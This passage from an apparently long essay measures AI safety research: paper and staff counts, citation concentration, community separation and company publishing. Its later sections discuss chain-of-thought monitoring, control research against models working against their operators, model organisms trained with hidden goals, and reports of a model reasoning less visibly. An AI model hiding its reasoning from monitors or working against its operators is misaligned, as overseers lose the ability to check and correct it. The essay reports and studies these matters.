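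Silva and Oduro's own count covers those three conferences and seven more, including the main ones on language processing and AI ethics. They found 34 safety papers among 6,946 in 2020 and 1,282 among 20,160 in 2025. Safety papers doubled about every 11 or 12 months, while the rest took about three and a half years to double. Here too the sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580. The trend was much the same among all the papers that passed their first, more inclusive screen, so it doesn't depend on how strict the second screen was. The two counts share most of their papers and both use DeepSeek models to classify them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

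Conferences also accept papers months after they are written, so any surge in AI papers during the summer of 2026 would hardly show in conference figures yet. If other preprints have multiplied sixfold in two years and safety preprints have not, safety's share of papers could be falling on arXiv while it rises at conferences. A count of safety preprints under a fixed definition would settle this.

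### Why 2% and 8% can both be right

Differing definitions probably don't explain most of the gap between ETO's 2% and the 8.3% for the 2026 conferences, because ETO's definition is broader, which should make its share higher.

The years covered explain much more of the difference. ETO's 2% is an average for 2018 to 2023, before most of the rise at conferences. The three conferences accepted 215 safety papers out of 22,661 between 2019 and 2023, or 0.9%. Silva and Oduro's totals for 2020 to 2023 also come to 0.9%. Over nearly the same years, safety's share at the conferences was therefore less than half of ETO's figure. The conference share then grew more than fivefold between 2023 and 2026, to 8.3%. ETO's first figure covers none of that period, and its latest data cover only one year of it.

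Safety's measured share of AI research also depends on which venues are counted. ETO's 2 million AI articles include many on applications, such as programs that read medical scans, which usually appear in the journals of their own fields. These articles enlarge the total but add few safety papers. The large machine-learning conferences concentrate on methods and language models, where much technical safety work belongs. ETO's collection is therefore better for estimating how much of the world's AI effort goes into safety, while the conferences are more informative about the research community that develops new models.

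The trend is less consistent in a third kind of venue, the websites of AI companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. Its author acknowledges that Anthropic's product teams may just have begun to publish more. The samples are small, and the levels are not comparable between companies because a blog post on a company's front page differs from a paper in an index.

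### A rising share and a widening gap

Safety research's share of papers at the three conferences rose about eighteenfold between 2019 and 2025, from 0.33% to 6.07%. The number of safety papers per year rose from 9 to 744, while the number of other papers rose from 2,692 to 11,505. The gap between them quadrupled, from 2,683 papers to 10,761.

While safety research is small, it can't close the gap in the number of papers by growing somewhat faster than other AI research. From 2024 to 2025, safety papers doubled from 370 to 744. Other AI papers grew by only 35%, but that was an increase of 2,970 papers. To keep the gap from widening that year, safety research would have had to add 2,970 papers too, growing to about nine times its 2024 size.

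For output, safety's share of papers is a better measure than the gap between the numbers of safety papers and other papers. The share shows how the research community divides its effort, and a field doesn't need as many papers as all the others combined. For awareness, the number of other papers matters, because any of them might contain a safety-relevant result. A safety researcher who followed all three conferences had more than four times as many other papers to check in 2025 as in 2019. But the field also had more people to share the work. The number of other papers for each safety paper fell by about 95%, from 299 in 2019 to 15 in 2025.

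The growth is also uneven within safety. Silva and Oduro classify 72% of safety papers under interpretability (studying how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) or alignment training. Four areas closer to the catastrophes that worry people such as Yudkowsky had 28 papers in total over six years, or 1.3%. These were scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, and "control" (methods that try to keep a model from doing harm even if it is working against its operators). The three-conference count is similar, with 657 papers on interpretability and nine on control. Much work in the smaller areas appears in company reports and on forums, so the low numbers don't show that nobody is doing it. But safety's rising share of conference papers is weak evidence of progress on those dangers.

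### The number of researchers

Counting people might measure the effort going into safety more directly than counting papers, but the counts are rougher. In September 2025 a forum analyst listed organisations working on AI safety and estimated their staff in full-time equivalents. The list had 620 technical staff at 68 active organisations and nearly 500 people in governance, policy and advocacy. In 2022 the same analyst had estimated about 300 technical staff and 100 others. A curve fitted to the technical figures from 2010 to 2025 gave growth of 21% a year, or a doubling every 3.6 years. The recent rise from 300 to 620 in three years was faster, at about 27% a year.

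A reader replied that capabilities staff were growing faster, at perhaps 30% to 40% a year. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than tripled, and the number of machine-learning papers had doubled roughly every two years. If capabilities staff grow by 35% a year and safety staff by 21%, the ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff halves in a little over six years.

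The evidence for the reply's estimate of capabilities staff growth is weak. OpenAI grew by about 78% a year, far above the reader's estimate, but its 3,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and safety researchers. Papers are a poor guide to staff numbers because one person can now write more of them. Still, only a large error would reverse the comparison with safety. If capabilities staff grew by only 25% a year, they would still outpace the fitted curve for safety, though not safety's recent growth of 27%.

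The safety figures also have problems. One academic objected that they count people at organisations that present themselves as safety organisations, and so miss most Chinese institutes, as well as university researchers who do safety work under another name. There was also some overcounting. The list credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, but a researcher there guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks in question. The academic expected the undercounting to be the larger error.

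Safety papers at the three conferences multiplied more than fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, while technical safety staff roughly doubled. People missing from the staff count would help explain the difference, since existing staff can't have become seven times as productive in three years. Most of the new papers come from outside the established safety organisations, whose staff the analyst counted. Safety research is therefore growing faster than the rest of AI if we count everyone who publishes a conference paper on safety, but probably more slowly if we count only the staff of dedicated organisations.

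### Papers per safety researcher

The estimates below show roughly how much each person would have to read. They divide the number of papers in several literatures by the 620 technical staff of 2025. They assume that only these people monitor the research and that no two of them read the same paper. The figure for language models in 2024 also assumes that the literature grew at a steady rate between 2019 and 2024.

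| Literature | Papers in a year | Papers per person |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at the three conferences, 2025 | 744 | 1 |
| All papers at the three conferences, 2025 | 12,249 | 20 |
| ETO's articles on large language models, 2024 | about 51,000 | about 80 |
| All of ETO's AI articles, average for 2019–2024 | about 330,000 | about 540 |

Reading the 20 conference papers, at two hours each, would take each person one working week a year. Reading the 540 articles at the same pace would take 1,080 hours, more than half a working year, and leave little time for research. Reading only their abstracts, at two minutes each, would take 18 hours.

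In practice, researchers don't divide the reading this way, and several people often need to know the same result, so the actual burden is heavier than the table shows. But if there are three times as many safety researchers as the analyst estimated, every figure in the last column falls by two thirds.

The trend in papers per safety researcher depends on which literature the researchers try to follow. The three conferences accepted about 17 papers for each technical safety researcher in 2022, and this rose modestly to 20 by 2025. Preprint submissions to cs.AI increased more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If technical safety staff grew by 21% a year over the same period, or 46% in total, the number of cs.AI papers per researcher roughly quadrupled.

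## Does a larger literature hide new results?

As the literature grows, researchers have to leave more of it unread. This does little harm if they pick out the important new papers, but a lot of harm if they mostly return to papers they already know. Most of the evidence on which happens comes from citations, the largest record of what researchers pay attention to.

### Why more papers could mean less attention for new ideas

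*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) argues that a field can publish so much that its central ideas stop changing.

One is overload. A reader can judge ten new papers a month on their merits, but has to sort a thousand quickly, usually by which well-known paper each one resembles. Reviewers are then less likely to accept a paper that doesn't resemble a well-known one, and other researchers are less likely to read or cite it. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of a famous paper and citing it, so each new publication adds to the citation lead of the most-cited papers.

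The other is crowding. A new idea normally spreads when a few people cite it, their readers find it in the reference lists, and some of those readers cite it in turn. Chu and Evans compare this to sand falling on a pile. When the grains fall slowly, one occasionally sets off a slide across the whole pile, but when they fall fast, small slides run into each other and none gets far. Similarly, when many new ideas appear at once, each may get a few readers but none enough to become known across the field.

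Reader overload and crowding need different remedies, because crowding could happen even if every reader judged papers fairly. A tool that rates papers by their content might help an overloaded reader, but it would do less to reduce crowding unless many people used it and looked at the same few papers, as subscribers to a shared digest do.

### What happened as fields grew

Chu and Evans tested their theory on 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. The database sorts papers into 241 subjects, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest. The biggest of all is electrical and electronic engineering, where citations shifted toward the top as the field grew:

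| Papers published per year | Share of citations to the top 0.1% | Share to the top 1% | Share to the least-cited half |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The top 1% nearly doubled its share of citations. The least-cited half lost more than half of its share, but the whole loss came before the field reached 50,000 papers a year. That half could have started with 43.7% of citations only if most papers in the count had one or two citations a year. Such low counts leave little room for any paper to get far more citations than the rest, which may help explain why citations were so evenly spread at first. Some of the later inequality may therefore have arisen simply because authors began to cite more papers.

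The list of most-cited papers is also more stable in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers with their ranking a year later. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the old order doesn't predict the new one. The predicted correlation rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. Part of this effect is again arithmetic, because the top papers in large fields have far more citations. Two papers with 10 and 12 citations a year can easily swap places by luck, while two with 1,000 and 1,200 rarely will.

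New papers became less likely to displace old ones as fields grew. The study uses a "disruption" score, which is positive if later authors tend to cite a paper without also citing the works it drew on. The predicted share of papers with a positive score falls from 49% in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000. But longer reference lists would lower the score even if papers were just as original, because an author who cites more papers is more likely to cite both the new work and its sources. Reference lists have grown in machine learning, with the average list at NeurIPS going from about 11 entries in 1987 to 61 in 2022 (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026, *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*).

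Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes. The main alternative explanation is a field's age. A young field might try many directions, settle on a productive one and then grow because of it, in which case its success would explain both its size and its fixed list of famous papers. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* checks this by including the calendar year in the analysis. A tenfold increase in papers then went with a rise of 0.09 in the rank correlation, about as much as 15 years of ageing. On that estimate, growth from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would raise the correlation by 0.18, well below the 0.49 in the simpler comparison.

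The appendix also gives some of the best evidence for overload. In electrical engineering, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to a top 1% paper when the field was ten times larger. The change is small, but it can't come from the arrival of newcomers with different training, because the analysis follows individual authors over time.

Even a fixed list of most-cited papers wouldn't prove that a field had stagnated. As Chu and Evans point out, the most-cited article in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has held first place since 1982, yet hardly anyone would call the field stagnant. The article describes a way to measure small quantities of protein. Biologists cite it because they use the method, so its citations are weak evidence of whether they notice new discoveries.

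### Citations at AI conferences

The data from 1960 to 2014 end before most of the growth in AI. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers the next decade, using 60,406 full-length papers from seven conferences on AI and language processing. One of them, NeurIPS, grew from 412 papers in 2014 to 4,036 in 2024. The Gini coefficient stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 over those years, without the steady rise that would be expected if growth concentrated attention. At most of the conferences, citations were most evenly spread around 2019 to 2021 and then became more concentrated.

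Values that high are common for citations. In *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026) found an average coefficient of 0.81 for the articles of 15 Nobel laureates, including Einstein and Feynman. Half of the articles received only 2.7% of the citations. Few people would conclude that physicists have neglected Einstein, so a high coefficient alone is not evidence of neglect.

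Ma and colleagues also asked whether citations kept up with the number of papers. For each conference and year, they calculated

ratio = (citations this year ÷ citations last year) ÷ (papers this year ÷ papers last year)

A ratio above 1 means that citations grew faster than papers. Two of the conferences show how it changed:

| Conference and year | Growth in papers | Growth in citations | Ratio |
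|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | × 1.49 | × 2.00 | 1.34 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | × 1.25 | × 1.25 | 1.00 |
| ICLR 2018 | × 1.70 | × 2.34 | 1.38 |
| ICLR 2024 | × 1.43 | × 1.32 | 0.92 |

Ma and colleagues draw two conclusions from these ratios that are hard to reconcile. They interpret the decline at every conference as diminishing returns from growth, but they also conclude that growth has not diluted the papers' impact, because the ten-year averages, between 1.46 and 2.34, are all above 1. Those averages are high largely because of the first year, so they are a poor guide to recent years. The NeurIPS ratio was 6.69 in 2015, and excluding that year lowers the NeurIPS average from 1.83 to 1.29 and the ICLR average from about 1.6 to 1.08. ICLR's ratio has been below 1 every year since 2021.

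The decline isn't good evidence of diminishing returns either. The citation figure for a year seems to cover every paper the conference has published since 2014. The language conference NAACL, for example, has 4,452 citations for 2017, when it did not meet. If a conference accepted 100 papers every year and each received 10 citations a year forever, its papers would receive 1,000 citations in the first year, 2,000 in the second and 3,000 in the third. The ratio of each year's citations to the previous year's would fall from 2 in the second year to 1.5 in the third and 1.11 in the tenth, even though each paper was cited as often as before.

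This also weakens a finding about individual research areas. In eight of nine areas, the ratio was significantly lower in years with more papers. One of the eight, which combines interpretability, fairness and applications, is the closest to safety research and grew from 21 papers in 2014 to 938 in 2024. But the way the citations accumulate would tend to lower the ratio over time in every area, and the number of papers rose over the same years.

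### Attention across computer science

Citations can become more unequal across a field even if their spread within one conference stays the same. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and used a Gini coefficient to measure how far each year's papers concentrated on the same words. The coefficient was steady until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. The Gini coefficient for citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly.

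The vocabulary more likely changed because the mix of subjects did. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025, so words common in AI would have become more dominant even if AI research itself had not narrowed. Size alone is a poor explanation, since computer science had been growing for decades before 2017 without such a change, and AI-written abstracts cannot explain a rise that began five years before ChatGPT. The citation figures leave out papers that nobody cited in a given year, so they would not show whether more papers were going uncited.

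Lu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a cycle in which a breakthrough produces a burst of new ideas and draws in researchers from elsewhere. In their account, these researchers then exhaust the ideas, leaving less variety for the next breakthrough. More than half of the 918,862 changes of subfield in their data were moves into AI. They count each noun that appears regularly in abstracts as one idea. This measure is crude because it includes the name of a new model but misses a new argument made in familiar words. They also say that too few years have passed since 2022 for a firm conclusion about language models.

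This kind of narrowing both helps and hinders safety researchers. More computer scientists now study the systems whose behaviour safety researchers need to understand, but fewer work on other approaches that might prove useful. A new result about language models also has to compete for attention with many more papers on the same subject.

### What else affects citations

If citations depend on who wrote a paper, good work by unknown authors may go unseen. In *Beyond Content*, Jie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether authors' connections predict citations, using 17,942 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They measured how many co-author links separated each author from the rest of the field. Papers by well-connected authors ranked higher in citations among papers of the same year. The correlation reached about 0.4, which accounts for roughly 15% of the variation in rank.

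Well-connected authors may also choose more popular topics or do better work. Jie and colleagues therefore trained a language model to predict a paper's citation rank from its text, mainly the title and abstract, and then added data on the authors' connections. This raised the share of the variation in rank that their analysis explained from 60.5% to about 60.9%. For a paper in the middle of the ranking, having a co-author much better connected than the first author was associated with a rise of only about four percentile points.

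On these figures, connections matter much less than a paper's subject, though the test may understate their effect. If well-connected groups decide which topics are fashionable, the language model's estimate attributes the group's advantage to the topic. The test may also overstate the effect of connections, because well-connected authors might get some of their extra citations by doing better work. The model can't detect this, since an abstract shows little about how careful an experiment was.

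Clear writing helps papers get cited a little. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that the most-cited tenth of NeurIPS papers scored 2.1 points higher than the least-cited tenth on a 0-to-100 readability scale. The average abstract's score fell from about 24 to 13 between 1987 and 2024. They also found that about 89% of acronyms in NeurIPS titles and abstracts appear fewer than ten times. When researchers give a known problem their own acronym, people who search for the usual term have a harder time finding the result.

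These effects show that citation counts reflect more than the value of a result, but none is large enough to show that citations mostly reward the wrong papers. When authors ask language models for references, the models' biases also affect which papers get cited.

### Does using AI narrow research?

AI tools might also narrow what scientists study. The largest study of this is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (Nature, 2026). They used a language model to find papers that applied AI methods among 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But as a group, their papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics.

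Hao and colleagues measured the range by converting each paper's title and abstract into a point on a map where similar texts lie close together. They took samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its most distant paper. AI papers had a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. They also clustered more tightly, which suggests that the result doesn't depend only on a few outlying papers. The main reason seems to be that AI methods work best where data is plentiful. But some of the difference may come from shared vocabulary, because two abstracts that describe neural networks resemble each other even if one is about asteroids and the other about skin cancer.

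Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They call this pattern "lonely crowds", because many people build on a popular paper but pay little attention to each other. Some pairs of papers in which neither cites the other were more similar than any pair linked by a citation. This could mean that researchers are repeating each other's work without knowing it.

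Each finding has a more innocent explanation. The papers that cite an AI paper cover a wider range of topics than those that cite a non-AI paper. A geologist and a cancer researcher who both cite an image-recognition method have no reason to cite each other. As for the very similar pairs, the sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation between them as pairs with one. The larger group will usually contain the closest match, even if nobody has overlooked anything.

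*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Among over a million papers, those that used or developed AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for creativity. The creativity measure combines novelty with citations, so if AI papers were cited more because AI is fashionable, their scores would rise even if they were no more original. The two studies can both be right, because individual AI papers may combine existing ideas in new ways while, as a group, they concentrate on the same data-rich topics.

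Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics because those fields develop AI methods. Their figures therefore don't show how AI tools are affecting safety research. The explanation about data may still apply to safety research, given Carlsmith's point that AI helps most where researchers can measure their success with a number.

### Concentration as a filter or a failure

Concentrated citations might be a sign that the field works well. No one can read thousands of papers, so it helps if researchers agree on a few worth knowing, which gives them shared methods and vocabulary and lets them build on each other's results. Hao and colleagues grant that overlapping attention may help replication and lead to solid, practical solutions. Papers can also become highly cited sooner in a large field. Chu and Evans estimate, from papers published in 1980, that a paper that eventually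 joined the top 0.1% took a median of nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field with 100,000. They consider this a bad sign, because it means ideas no longer gather support gradually. But it is partly good news for anyone worried about missed findings, since the papers that do become highly cited are noticed quickly.

Papers at the leading conferences are also rarely ignored completely. Ma and colleagues found that between 0.9% and 3.7% of papers had no citations, depending on the conference. The typical paper at ICLR had 35. Some of those are self-citations, but most of these papers have probably found at least a few readers.

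The filter may be failing by selecting the wrong papers. Individual authors cite famous papers more often as their field grows, and the less famous papers are unlikely to have all got worse at the same time. Some papers go unnoticed for years before anyone recognises their value. Reviewers also seem less sure of their judgement. In 73,089 reviews that Lu and colleagues examined, average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. They dispute the view that concentration is simply efficient, arguing that a field can pursue its leading approach while keeping enough variety to produce the next one, and that nobody can reliably predict where the next one will come from.

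This argument is strongest for research that may matter only if circumstances change. A filter that suits current models could discard work that researchers would need if the next generation had a different design. But the sociologist James Evans co-authored all three studies that find narrowing or fixed canons, so they are less independent than three studies by unrelated teams, even though their datasets differ.

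The evidence for some concentration is good, but the evidence that it hides important results is weak. A Gini coefficient can't show whether important results are hidden. Suppose that only one of the five papers with 0, 1, 4, 15 and 80 citations contains an important safety result. The coefficient is 0.70 whether that paper has 80 citations, which would mean the filter has worked, or none, which would mean it has failed.

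A better test would be to have experts read a random sample of little-cited papers without knowing the authors or the citation counts. If they found almost nothing of value, that would be evidence that the filter is useful. But even a small share of valuable papers could matter. The less-cited half of the 2025 papers from the three large conferences will contain about 6,000 papers. If 1% of them held a result that safety researchers needed, that would be about 60 papers from a single year.

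### Concentration within safety research

No study seems to have measured whether citations within AI safety research are becoming more concentrated. ETO's figures for American safety articles give a rough minimum for their concentration in one period, when about 14% of the articles received 68% of the citations. If citations were spread evenly within that group and evenly among the remaining articles, the Gini coefficient would be 0.68 − 0.14, or 0.54. The real value must be higher, because citations vary within both groups. That level of concentration would be unremarkable next to the Gini coefficients of 0.6 to 0.8 at AI conferences, and a single figure can't show a trend.

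The closest study covers research on bias in AI systems, which ETO counts as safety but narrower definitions leave out. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers for *Whose fairness?*. The papers had an average of 93.5 citations but a median of only 9, so the less-cited half received at most about 5% of the total. Much of this may be due to age, since nearly half of the papers appeared in 2024 or later and had little time to be cited.

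Shrestha and colleagues are more concerned about who writes the papers. First authors in the United States produced 48.7% of them, and the Gini coefficient for the number of papers per country was 0.78 across the 52 countries in the sample. They worry that bias-reduction methods developed in a few places may fail elsewhere. Reading the existing literature better would not solve this problem, because nobody has written the missing papers.

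How much the theory of overload applies to safety depends on which field a safety researcher follows. The three large conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025. By the standards of Chu and Evans, that is a small field, where new papers often displace the top ones. The literature on large language models, with about 51,000 articles in 2024, is toward the crowded end of their range. New results in declared safety papers may therefore have a fair chance of being noticed, while safety-relevant results elsewhere have to compete with many more papers.

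Citations can help test this by showing whether safety papers increasingly cite the same old works, how soon they cite new ones, and how often they cite papers from outside the field. They are less useful for judging whether the people who need a particular result know about it. A finding about how to monitor a model's reasoning may matter to only a few dozen people, so ten citations from them could be plenty.

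A famous paper can also contain a finding that safety researchers miss. The invented *Faster Answers through Hidden Reasoning* might collect 2,000 citations from engineers who want to cut their computing costs by 40%. It would look like one of the best-known papers of its year in a citation index, even if no safety researcher had read the finding in its appendix.

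## Where safety-relevant results appear

A researcher can know the safety literature well and still miss a result published elsewhere. Safety-relevant results come from people with no ties to safety organisations, from neighbouring fields, from websites and forums, and from companies that publish only part of what they learn.

### Papers from outside the safety organisations

At the three large conferences, most of the growth in safety papers has come from outside the established safety organisations. The compilers could link 5 papers to a safety organisation or funder in 2019 and 150 in 2026, while the number of unlinked papers rose from 4 to 804. Someone who followed only the organisations and funders on the compilers' list would have seen about one in six of the 2026 papers.

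The compilers looked for links by searching each paper's first page and acknowledgements for organisations on their list, then had a language model check the matches. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share from 15.7% to about 17.5%, and a longer list of organisations might raise it further. Some safety organisations also keep in touch with outsiders by writing papers with them. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 safety papers over the whole period but led 42.

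The unlinked papers are fairly easy to find by searching, because the classifier recognised them from their titles and abstracts alone. But researchers also hear about new work from colleagues, mentors and the newsletters of organisations they know, and they probably hear less about outside work that way. How much they miss depends on how good that work is, which nobody seems to have measured. The compilers could compare linked and unlinked papers using the seven-point score they gave each safety paper, but that score measures how centrally a paper addresses safety, not whether its results are worth knowing.

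### Separate research communities

Neighbouring fields can also work on similar problems with little contact. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how separated safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers. Of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model also judged relevant.

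A paper that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety, and one that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers. They then built a network of 4,564 people by linking any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out everyone with only one paper in the collection.

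In this network, 83.1% of links joined two authors on the same side. The share was lower for each side separately, at 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. This looks like a mistake but isn't one. For every 1,000 links, the percentages imply the following numbers:

| Link between | Number per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 469 |
| Two ethics researchers | 362 |
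| A safety researcher and an ethics researcher | 169 |

Each of the 169 links across the divide counts once in the overall figure, but it counts against both sides in their separate percentages. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 490 of the 1,000 links would have crossed the divide.

The real separation is probably smaller than this comparison suggests. When two people write a safety paper together, it moves both of their labels toward safety, so co-authors tend to end up on the same side. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels, but this can't correct for the problem because shuffling also removes the link between a shared paper and its authors' labels. The two sides also overlap, with just over half of the 4,564 authors having papers that matched both safety and ethics terms. Someone whose papers matched only safety terms can't have co-written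 a paper with someone whose papers matched only ethics terms, so every link between the two sides involves at least one author from this mixed group.

According to the study's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities, but the results give this figure for authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 5% of authors were involved in 88.1% of them. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration arises because a few people have very many co-authors, and little of it is due to the divide between safety and ethics. The distances between researchers are better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with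 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, which is a real but modest difference.

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship because it shows active collaboration, and they consider citations a noisy sign of influence. Co-authorship is a weaker measure of awareness than citations, since a safety researcher can read ethics papers every week without writing one. They acknowledge that they measured social separation and that ideas may still pass between the fields.

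The study also compares safety with ethics, not with capabilities. Its filter removed about 96,000 papers, including most of the capabilities literature, so the network doesn't measure how much contact safety researchers have with capabilities researchers.

No published study seems to have measured how often safety papers and capabilities papers cite each other. The researchers who compiled the three-conference count suggest analysing citations as future work, but their example is whether papers from safety organisations cite papers from outside them. A study of citations between safety and capabilities papers would need to compare the rate it found with the rate expected by chance. Safety papers made up about 6% of the three conferences' papers in 2025, so a capabilities paper with 50 references picked at random from that year's papers would cite about three safety papers.

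A citation study would also have to separate citations of findings from citations of tools. Safety researchers who test a model usually cite the report that introduced it, even if they learned nothing from the report. If most citations of capabilities papers were like this, the two literatures would look closely connected even if safety researchers missed most of the relevant findings.

### Preprints, reports and forum posts

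Some safety topics hardly appear at the large conferences. Of the 2,328 safety papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, nine were about control and five about model organisms. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study it. The classifier assigned each paper only one topic, so some of the 53 papers it labeled as monitoring may also be about control. But even if all 53 were counted as control, the topic would account for less than 3% of the safety papers.

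Research on monitoring models' written reasoning, for example, is scattered across several venues. Most advanced models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and people or other programs can read it for signs of harmful plans. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued for this method in an arXiv preprint, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, calling it imperfect but promising and warning that it may be fragile. Since then, OpenAI has published a study on its alignment blog, and a forum user has collected evidence on LessWrong. The UK's AI Security Institute published an introduction on its own website, *Technical primer* (2026), which defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

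A search limited to conference proceedings would probably miss all four. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they are unreviewed and because the same paper often appears later at a conference and would be counted twice. These are good reasons for a study of co-authorship, but applying the same rule to a literature search would miss much of the work on control and monitoring. A search that includes preprints, however, leaves the reader to judge the quality of unreviewed work.

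### What companies publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. A language model helped identify 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. The study's definition of this research is broad and includes problems that arise after a company releases a product.

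When Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, the companies had 1,527 papers on generative AI, with an average of 78 citations each, while the universities had 3,578, with an average of 22. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. Citations may partly reflect the companies' fame, but a researcher who ignored company work would miss much of what others in the field discuss.

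Company work is also easy to miss by accident. OpenAlex, a large open index of research papers, contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues had to collect them from the company's website. Even then, their data lacked the full record of one of OpenAI's best-known papers, which describes how to train a language model to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all the OpenAI papers in the study. An ordinary literature search will probably miss many lesser-known papers, since even a team studying company research missed this one.

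Strauss and colleagues are most worried about problems that appear once people use a model. They found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. They searched titles and abstracts for particular terms, so they may have missed papers that described the same problems in other words. University researchers could not fill the gap just by taking more interest in it, because the companies hold the records of users' conversations, reports of failures and results of internal tests, most of which outsiders can't see.

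### What companies withhold

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have reasons not to publish, because research on a product's harms can hurt sales and expose the company to lawsuits, and other results might help competitors. They found signs that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep decline at Google DeepMind. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers there described more difficulty getting permission to publish. That account is second-hand, and a fall in publications doesn't show how many important findings a company has withheld.

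In 2026, for example, many outsiders learned about a change that mattered for safety from journalists, not from a research paper. In September, The Information reported that OpenAI was working on a technique that would make its models show less of their reasoning. Marcus (2026) argued in *Red Alert* that this could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers said OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. A 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers to report such changes.

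Outsiders can try to study the same question on public models, but they have few to choose from. Astra is reportedly a looped model, which passes its internal results through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines whether more loops make written reasoning less useful for monitoring. The paper describes Ouro as the only known open family of models that reasons well and allows the number of loops to be varied. A result from one family may not apply to a company's much larger model.

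Unpublished results limit every literature review. If companies withhold 30 of the 100 results that bear on a question, a search that finds 90% of the published ones has excellent recall by the usual measure, but it would find only 63 of the 100. The missing results are also unlikely to be a random sample, since companies have the strongest reasons to withhold findings about their newest models and most serious failures. Companies do publish some unwelcome results, as OpenAI did in November 2026 with evidence that its own models will become harder to monitor.

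### A capabilities result that matters for safety

That evidence connects monitoring with *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Researchers often measure progress in pretraining by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. If the text has N pieces and the model gave the correct pieces probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

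perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to the correct pieces of text, and the formula includes no measure of safety. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. At a probability of 4/5, the perplexity would be 1.25, and with perfect prediction it would be 1.

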